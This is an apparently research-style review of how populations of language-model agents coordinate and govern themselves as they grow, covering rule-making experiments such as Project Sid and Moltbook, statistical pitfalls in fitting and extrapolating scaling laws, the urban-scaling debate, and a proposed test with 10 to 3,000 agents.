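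Agents obeyed the original tax law and changed their payments when it changed. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, agents voted to cut the tax rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and average payments fell to 9 percent. When the researchers kept the law fixed despite the agents' feedback, payments stayed the same. This is good evidence that the rule change, not just the campaigning, altered behaviour. But the researchers wrote the first law, created the voting system and planted the campaigners.

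The largest run that *Project Sid* analyses had 500 agents and tracked the spread of ideas. The designers placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke religion, in one town and counted other agents as direct converts if they used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster". The number of converts was still rising after two hours. The run shows that agents pass on what they hear, but the religion gave them no rules to enforce or amend. With more than 1,000 agents, the server could not keep up and agents sometimes stopped responding.

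Larger simulations also focus on opinions and behaviour. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation of a city with more than 10,000 agents, was used to study political polarisation and reactions to a basic income, which the designers imposed. Ren and colleagues describe OASIS, a simulated social network for up to millions of agents, as a tool for studying viral information, echo chambers and polarisation. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), the world in such simulators is more a stage than a closed economy, and supply and demand seldom set prices.

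### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, and the homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives 2.8 million.

The number of registered accounts overstates the size of the population that interacts. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of activity by 148,335 agents. Of these, 85.6 percent took part in only one community. Nearly two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9 percent of interacting pairs commented on each other's posts.

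Feng and colleagues nevertheless report that communities developed norms. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model identified at least one such group in 130 communities. However, they gave the model only the ten posts closest to the centre of each group, which were bound to be alike because the posts had been grouped by similarity. Posts may also be similar because they come from similar models or one script, even if members share no expectation about how they should post.

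Complaints are better evidence of a norm. Automated posts for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57 percent of all posts, and 96 percent on one day in February. Communities unrelated to such trading had 886 posts that discussed the token posts, and 305 of these complained about them. Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had not reached. The complaints show that agents objected to spam, but not that they adopted a rule against it or removed the posts.

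People supply many of the rules that Moltbook's agents follow. The platform came with communities, votes and reputation scores, and owners can give their agents instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set of instructions, which tells an agent to avoid controversial opinions and not to post when in doubt. If that agent stays out of a quarrel, it may be obeying its owner rather than following a community norm.

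*Governance by Design* (2026) cites research by Yee and Sharma on norms, specialised roles and cooperation among Moltbook's agents, but finds no mechanism that could turn those norms into governance. Meta bought the platform in March 2026, so a company controls its rules.

### Where researchers have tested rule-making

| Study | N | Institution | Who supplied it | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
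| Piatti and colleagues | 5 | Discussion | Designers | Survival of the resource |
| Rehm | 5 | Binding laws | Agents wrote laws under a built-in voting system | Survival without starvation |
| Gupta and colleagues | 10 | Policy votes and punishment | Agents wrote policies under a built-in voting system | Rounds survived |
| Faulkner and colleagues | 8 and 20 | Elected leaders | Designers created the office, agents filled it | Survival and total catch |
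| Ren and colleagues | 20 | Reputation and gossip | Designers set the procedure, agents made the judgements | Cooperation |
| *Project Sid* | 29 | Tax law | Designers wrote it, agents amended it | Taxes paid |
| Regmi and colleagues | 100 | Market | Designers | Revenue, wages and prices |
| *Project Sid* | 500 | Religion | Designers | Spread of keywords |
| AgentSociety | More than 10,000 | Basic income | Designers | Opinions and behaviour |
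| OASIS | Up to millions | Social-media features | Designers | Spread of information and opinions |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 | Communities and votes | Platform | Posting patterns and complaints |

None of these studies measured whether more than 29 agents could make or change a binding rule. Even in the smaller groups, people designed the institutions' procedures and agents filled in the content. In other experiments, thousands of agents settled on a word and 256 agents chose their own roles, but those choices were not binding. Willis and colleagues concluded from simulations with 512 users that large groups need reputation, communication or limits on what agents can do, but did not test any of these.

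Cost is probably one reason for the gap. The 91 runs by Regmi and colleagues used 21.5 billion tokens, or about 236 million per run of 100 agents. At the same rate per agent, one run with four thousand agents would use about 9.4 billion tokens, and comparing ten runs with an institution to ten without would use about 190 billion. Large tests would be much cheaper if the agents were programs that models wrote in advance, as in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. Such programs could pay a fine or vote on a numerical quota, but they could not evaluate a proposal that their code did not cover.

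## Can a law fitted to a limited range of sizes be trusted beyond it?

Few tests have used large populations, so a developer who wants to know how four thousand agents will behave has to extrapolate from much smaller groups. Sceptics think a formula fitted to small groups is a poor guide to large ones, however closely it fits the small-group data. Others reply that extrapolation can work if the formula describes the process that produces the results.

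### A close fit and a bad forecast

Suppose a swarm's output, as a multiple of one agent's output, follows the universal scalability law with a waiting share of 0.02 and a pairwise cost of 0.00002:

X(N) = N / (1 + 0.02(N − 1) + 0.00002N(N − 1)).

A researcher who doesn't know this formula measures output at 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents and gets 8.5, 14.4, 22.1 and 29.6. To fit a power law, the researcher takes logarithms, which turn Y = aN^b into the straight line log Y = log a + b log N, and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The result is Y = 2.24N^0.60, with an R² (the share of the variation in log Y that the line accounts for) of 0.98.

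For 1,000 agents, the power law predicts an output of about 144. But output peaks at about 221 agents and then falls, so the true value for 1,000 agents is about 24, which is no more than the output of 49 agents.

| Agents | True output | Power law | Waiting only (s = 0.0214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 21.8 |
| 80 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
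| 221 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 38.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 144 | 44.7 |

The four measurements already give reason to doubt that the power law holds beyond 80 agents. The exponent falls from 0.77 between 10 and 20 agents to 0.62 between 20 and 40, and to 0.42 between 40 and 80, whereas a true power law would have the same exponent throughout. R² is still high because output more than triples over this range, and almost any steadily rising curve would capture most of that increase. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) likewise point out, for cities, that an R² close to 1 is not evidence that the model could plausibly have produced the data.

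### Too narrow a range, too few rivals

A common rule of thumb is that a power law should look roughly straight on logarithmic axes over at least two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, in both quantities. In the example, N grows by a factor of 8 and output by a factor of 3.5. With an exponent of 0.60, output would grow a hundredfold only if N grew about 2,150-fold, from 10 agents to 21,500. That is a demanding standard for a slowly growing quantity, but the researcher's data fall far short of it. The forecast then extends the range of sizes by a further factor of 12.5, which is more than the measurements covered.

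The researcher also tried only one curve, the power law. It is off by 5 to 6 percent on each measurement, while a curve that includes waiting but no pairwise overhead, shown in the last column of the table, comes within 1.4 percent of every one. Comparing the two would have ruled out the power law. But the better curve still predicts nearly twice the true output at 1,000 agents, and it has no peak.

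*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed how often researchers fail to compare a power law with other curves. It examined power laws that describe how often values of different sizes occur, such as large and small earthquakes, rather than how output grows with size. Of 24 data sets that others had thought followed a power law, seven clearly did not. The other 17 were consistent with one, but most of them also fit some other curve. The power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves that can't be told apart within the data can give enormously different predictions outside them.

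Even a researcher who guesses the right formula needs precise measurements. Suppose the researcher calculates the two constants of the universal scalability law from the outputs at 40 and 80 agents. If the measurement at 80 is 2 percent too high, the forecast output for 1,000 agents is 40, and if it is 2 percent too low, the forecast is 17. At 80 agents the law's pairwise term reduces output by only about 5 percent, so a small error in measured output causes a large error in the estimate of that term.

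### Changes outside the range

In this example the same formula holds at every size. Real populations can also start to behave differently at a size nobody has tested. In some of Flint and colleagues' simulations, experiments with up to 1,000 agents would have missed the size at which one word became certain to win.

Smaller populations may give some warning of such a change. As these simulated populations grew, they began to take longer to agree on the less favoured word than on the other, and eventually they stopped agreeing on it. Researchers who measured only which word won would have missed this sign. But the size and timing of the delay varied between models, so it is not a reliable warning.

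A forecast also needs a scaling rule. The power law in the example assumes that a thousand agents will share their work in the same way as eighty did. If the developer reorganises the swarm and cuts both the waiting share and the pairwise cost to a tenth, output at 1,000 agents is about 200, which is more than the power law predicted. Output at that size can therefore be 24 or 200, depending on how the swarm is organised. In games where the incentive to cooperate shrinks as the group grows, a fitted curve combines the effects of size and incentive, so it will fail for a developer who keeps the incentive constant.

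### Scores near the top of the scale

A test that is too easy can produce a flat curve, because a larger group may coordinate much worse than a smaller one and still score close to the maximum. Dochkina's groups of 64 to 256 agents all scored close to the maximum on such a test.

Harder tasks are the best remedy. When none are available, counting failures helps, because a fall in the success rate from 99 to 98 percent looks small but doubles the number of failures. A developer who runs a million jobs would have 20,000 failures instead of 10,000.

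### When "no significant difference" means "no decline"

Dochkina also reports a p-value of 0.61 for the differences in quality between these group sizes and concludes that quality did not degrade. A p-value of 0.61 means that if size had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 61 percent of the time. Small or noisy experiments often give high p-values even when there is a real difference, so this result does not show that size had no effect.

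Suppose a swarm's true success rate falls from 80 to 70 percent as it grows, and researchers run 50 jobs at each size. They have only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant fall. If they treat every non-significant result as evidence of stability, they will usually report that the swarm performs just as well at the larger size, even though its failure rate has risen from 20 to 30 percent.

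An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers assume that there is an important difference and ask whether the data rule it out:

1. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. They test whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin.
3. They test whether the data rule out a rise larger than the margin.
4. If the data rule out both, they conclude that the results are equivalent within that margin.

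This procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With the usual 5 percent threshold for each test, it amounts to checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. A developer who worries only about decline can skip the third step.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used this test to compare debate with self-correction in teams of thirty. Self-correction scored 1.9 percentage points higher on the arithmetic problems, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.2 points in favour of debate to 3.9 points in favour of self-correction. This interval is good evidence that the methods are within 5 points of each other, the margin that Bertalanič and Fortuna used, but not that they are within 3. The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, and researchers who choose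 it after seeing the data can make almost any two methods look equivalent.

Showing that nothing has changed also takes a lot of data. If the true success rate is 80 percent at both sizes, researchers need about 1,100 runs at each size for an 80 percent chance of confirming that the rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. That many runs would take little compute for ten agents answering exam questions, but a lot for a thousand agents building software.

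### Scaling laws for cities

Researchers have argued about these problems for longest in the study of cities, where they have data on thousands of populations of very different sizes. In 2007, the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues proposed that a city's population predicts most of its other properties through a power law, Y = aN^β. They drew an analogy with Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its mass. (This β is an ordinary scaling exponent.) They sorted properties into three classes:

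- Infrastructure, such as road surface, has an exponent below 1, because people in larger cities share it more efficiently.
- Individual needs, such as housing and household electricity, have an exponent of about 1.
- Results of social interaction, such as income and patents, have an exponent above 1.

Bettencourt later derived exponents from a simple theory. It assumes that the number of meetings per person grows with density, N/A, where N is the city's population and A is its area, and that the cost of crossing the city grows with its width, √A. If a city spreads out until the benefits of meeting balance the cost of travel, N/A is proportional to √A, so A is proportional to N^(2/3).

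Roads and pipes have to cover the distance between neighbours, which is about √(A/N). For N people, the total length is therefore proportional to N × √(A/N), or N^(5/6). If people meet on this network rather than across the whole area, the number of meetings per person is proportional to N/N^(5/6), or N^(1/6), and the total number of meetings is proportional to N^(7/6). According to this theory, doubling a city's population reduces infrastructure per person by about 11 percent and raises social output per person by about 12 percent.

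According to *Tomography of scaling* (2019), the original claim prompted a very large number of studies, on subjects including green space, carbon dioxide emissions, wealth and crime. Critics then raised three objections.

**City boundaries.** Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. They started with 8,850 small districts, joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, and then added places from which enough people commuted. They varied the density and commuting thresholds and the minimum size of a city. Wherever they drew the boundaries, most properties grew roughly in proportion to population, including income, which the theory predicts should grow faster.

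Patents did not follow a stable law either. The exponent was clearly above 1 when Arcaute and colleagues included every city with at least 10,000 people, but when they raised the minimum to 50,000, they could not rule out an exponent of exactly 1. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, and some places with fewer than 2,000 people had at least one. Cambridge had far more patents than its size would suggest, so a city's history and its university can matter more than its population.

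Changing the boundaries can even reverse the conclusion. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) reports an exponent of 1.175 for one property of French cities when cities are defined by density, and 0.849 when they are defined by how places function together. Doubling a city's population therefore raises the amount per person by 13 percent under the first definition and lowers it by 10 percent under the second. The objection is weaker for income in the United States, which *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) found grew faster than population under many, though not all, definitions of a city.

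A fitted exponent can depend on the model's statistical assumptions. The usual method of fitting a line to logarithms gives every city the same weight, so the many small ones dominate. In Brazil, the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities hold half of the population but make up less than 4 percent of the data points. For AIDS deaths there, Leitão and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.61 from a model dominated by small municipalities and 1.04 from one that gave every person the same weight.

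Leitão and colleagues compared five statistical models on 15 data sets. All five models assumed that the average follows a power law, but they differed in how cities scatter around it. For cinema attendance in European cities, changing only the assumption about scatter moved the exponent from 1.46 to 1.00. The researchers judged that four data sets showed proportional growth, four showed faster growth, three showed slower growth and four were inconclusive. For 12 of the 15 data sets, none of the five models fit well enough to pass a statistical test.

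**Growth over time.** Even a reliable comparison of cities may not show what happens when one city grows. Suppose a city of 1 million people has ten times as much traffic delay as a city of 100,000, which gives an exponent of 1. If delay in each city quadruples when its own population doubles, the exponent for growth is 2, and the comparison between cities badly underestimates the effect of growth. In 2018, Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy examined traffic delays in 101 US cities between 1982 and 2014. They found that the curve for all the cities together was unrelated to how delays changed as individual cities grew, and that delay depended on a city's history as well as its population.

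The theory of why cities scale may also hold only below a certain size. Chen (2013), in *An allometric scaling relation based on logistic growth of cities*, argues that a city's population and area each grow quickly at first and then level off, so the power law relating them is only an approximation that works while the city is not too large.

These disputes continue. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) describes the definition of a city as a serious unsolved problem, and *Valeriepieris Circles Reveal City and Regional Boundaries in England and Wales* (2025) still calls the scaling laws a subject of debate.

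All three objections apply to populations of agents. A population's size depends on whether researchers count idle agents, just as the apparent productivity of open-source teams depended on how long a developer could be absent and still count as a member. An analysis that includes many small populations and a few large ones will mostly describe the small ones. Nearly all experiments with agents start a separate population at each size, whereas in practice someone may add agents to a swarm that already has its own conventions, files and unresolved conflicts.

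### When a mechanism makes extrapolation reasonable

Scaling laws can hold over a very wide range of sizes. Metabolic rate follows a power of body mass from bacteria to whales, and biologists have a theory of why it should. Defenders of extrapolation therefore argue that the sceptics' objections apply mainly to curves that researchers choose for their fit rather than for a reason based on how the system works.

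The worked example supports this reply. The researcher's forecast for 1,000 agents ranged from 17 to 40 because total output at 80 agents contains little information about the pairwise cost. But the researcher could measure that cost directly by recording how much time agents spend making their work consistent with one another's. If the waiting share is known and this measurement is within 10 percent of the true value, the forecast narrows to between 23 and 26. The forecast still depends on both costs staying the same as the swarm grows, but the researcher can check that at each new size.

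*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* provides the best test of this approach with language-model agents. Its formula for effective team size comes from the statistics of correlated answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated the formula's constants from teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents and used it to predict the results for teams of 7 to 30. The table shows the average prediction error for this formula and three others.

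| Teams | Correlation falls with size (2 constants) | Fixed correlation (1 constant) | Power law (3 constants) | Logistic curve (3 constants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.5% | 8.3% | 32.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama | 11.9% | 14.1% | 40.8% | 69.7% |
| Ministral | 5.8% | 6.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Mixed | 27.4% | 27.4% | 38.5% | 80.6% |

For teams of a single model, the errors were below 12 percent, compared with at least 31 percent for the power law. A pilot with five agents can therefore help predict the results for thirty. However, the comparison put the power law and the logistic curve at a disadvantage, because each had three constants to estimate from only three sizes. Curves that flexible can fit chance variation in the small teams and carry it into the forecast. The formula with a fixed correlation did nearly as well as the full one, so most of the success came from treating the agents'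 answers as correlated.

Many of the predictions were also easy. For debate on the MMLU-Hard questions, the fitted formula gives an effective team size of 1.14 for five agents and 1.17 for thirty, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by about 3 percent. Effective team size levelled off in this way in seven of the nine combinations of task and method for Qwen. In the other two, it more than doubled between five agents and thirty, which made them a much harder test.

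Success at thirty agents also does not justify a forecast for a thousand. The step from 5 agents to 30 is a sixfold increase, while the step from 30 to 1,000 is a further 33-fold increase, and small uncertainties grow over that range. For self-correction on the arithmetic problems, the confidence interval for the rate at which correlation falls with team size ran from 0.22 to 0.29. With the other constant held at 0.34, this gives an effective team size of 5.3 to 6.4 for thirty agents but 13 to 21 for a thousand.

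The mechanism may also change. In each round of a debate among thirty agents, every agent reads up to 120 tokens from each of 29 teammates, or about 3,500 tokens. With a thousand agents, each would read about 120,000 tokens per round, and the whole team would read 120 million. Agents might overlook most of the answers or follow the majority more closely, and either would alter the correlation assumed in the formula. The large error for mixed teams shows that a forecast can be wrong even at thirty agents when the population is less uniform. Bertalanič and Fortuna do not claim that the law holds beyond thirty agents, and they recommend a new pilot for larger teams.

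The formula by Kim and colleagues accounted for only 37 percent of the variation in data left out of the fit, but it was still useful for choosing between arrangements. A developer may therefore be able to predict which of two arrangements will work better at a larger size without being able to predict how well either will work. That prediction could still fail if the best arrangement changes with size, for example if ten agents coordinate well as equals but a thousand need a leader.

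### Criteria for a scaling law

A developer has good reason to use a scaling law beyond its original range only if the researchers who propose it have done most of the following:

- stated what they measured, over which sizes and under which scaling rule
- covered at least two orders of magnitude in N, and checked that the result survives other reasonable ways of counting members
- predicted larger populations that they had left out of the fit, and done so better than rival curves and a forecast of no change
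- explained the mechanism, and measured its constants separately where possible
- said at what size, or under what conditions, they expect the law to fail.

None of the laws for language-model agents described so far meets all five. The formula for effective team size comes closest, but it covers only teams of 2 to 30 agents, a 15-fold range.

### A test with 10 to 3,000 agents

A direct test could use six population sizes: 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Researchers would fit their formulas to results from the four smallest sizes and predict the results for the two largest. The fitted range would cover a factor of 30, and the forecasts would extend it by another factor of 10. If the results changed sharply between two neighbouring sizes, the researchers could test sizes in between to see how abrupt the change was.

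The agents could play a repeated public goods game, and the main measure would be the share of attainable welfare they achieve. To test governance as well as cooperation, the researchers would change the game halfway through so that the best rule for the first half became a bad one, then measure how long each population took to replace it.

An experiment could compare three scaling rules. Under the first, all members would share the benefit of each contribution equally, so a contributor's private return would shrink as the population grew. Under the second, the private return would be the same at every size. The third would keep that constant return and also let each agent see what ten fixed neighbours had contributed. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the incentive, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of local information.

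**Institutions.** Half of the populations could vote on fines and choose inspectors, and would pay for both. The other half would have neither power. Each ballot would contain ten proposals drawn at random, to keep the reading per voter constant.

Half of the populations would be copies of one model, and the other half would mix models from several developers in the same proportions at every size.

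These choices give 72 combinations of size and conditions. A graded measure such as welfare needs far fewer runs than a count of successes and failures. If welfare varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 20 runs per combination would give a good chance of confirming that two sizes are equivalent within 5 points. With 20 rounds per run and 2,000 tokens per agent in each round, the 1,440 runs would use about 43 billion tokens, twice as many as the simulation of the Nepali town used. The two largest sizes would account for about 90 percent of that total.

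This budget holds only if communication stays limited. If every agent read a 50-token message from every other agent in each round, a single run with 3,000 agents would use about 9 billion tokens. For the decision to contribute, simulations based on stored choice probabilities could cover more population sizes with little compute.

Before running the two largest population sizes, researchers with different views would publicly register numerical forecasts with margins of error. The views differ enough for the results to count against some of them.

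| View | What its supporters could forecast for 1,000 and 3,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Coordination worsens | Welfare keeps falling, even when the private return stays constant |
| Larger populations do as well or better | Welfare is no more than 5 points below its level at 300 agents |
| Outcomes change abruptly | The kind of outcome changes near a size named in advance |
| Institutions matter more | Populations that can vote keep their welfare while the others lose theirs |
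| There is no general law | The effect of size has opposite directions under different scaling rules |

Forecasters should also state in advance what result would refute their forecast. For example, supporters of institutions would have to accept that their forecast had failed if populations that could vote, fine and inspect did much worse at 3,000 agents than at 300. They could not conclude afterwards that the agents had needed a different institution. The sceptics would have to accept that theirs had failed if a single formula predicted the results at both of the largest sizes under all three scaling rules.
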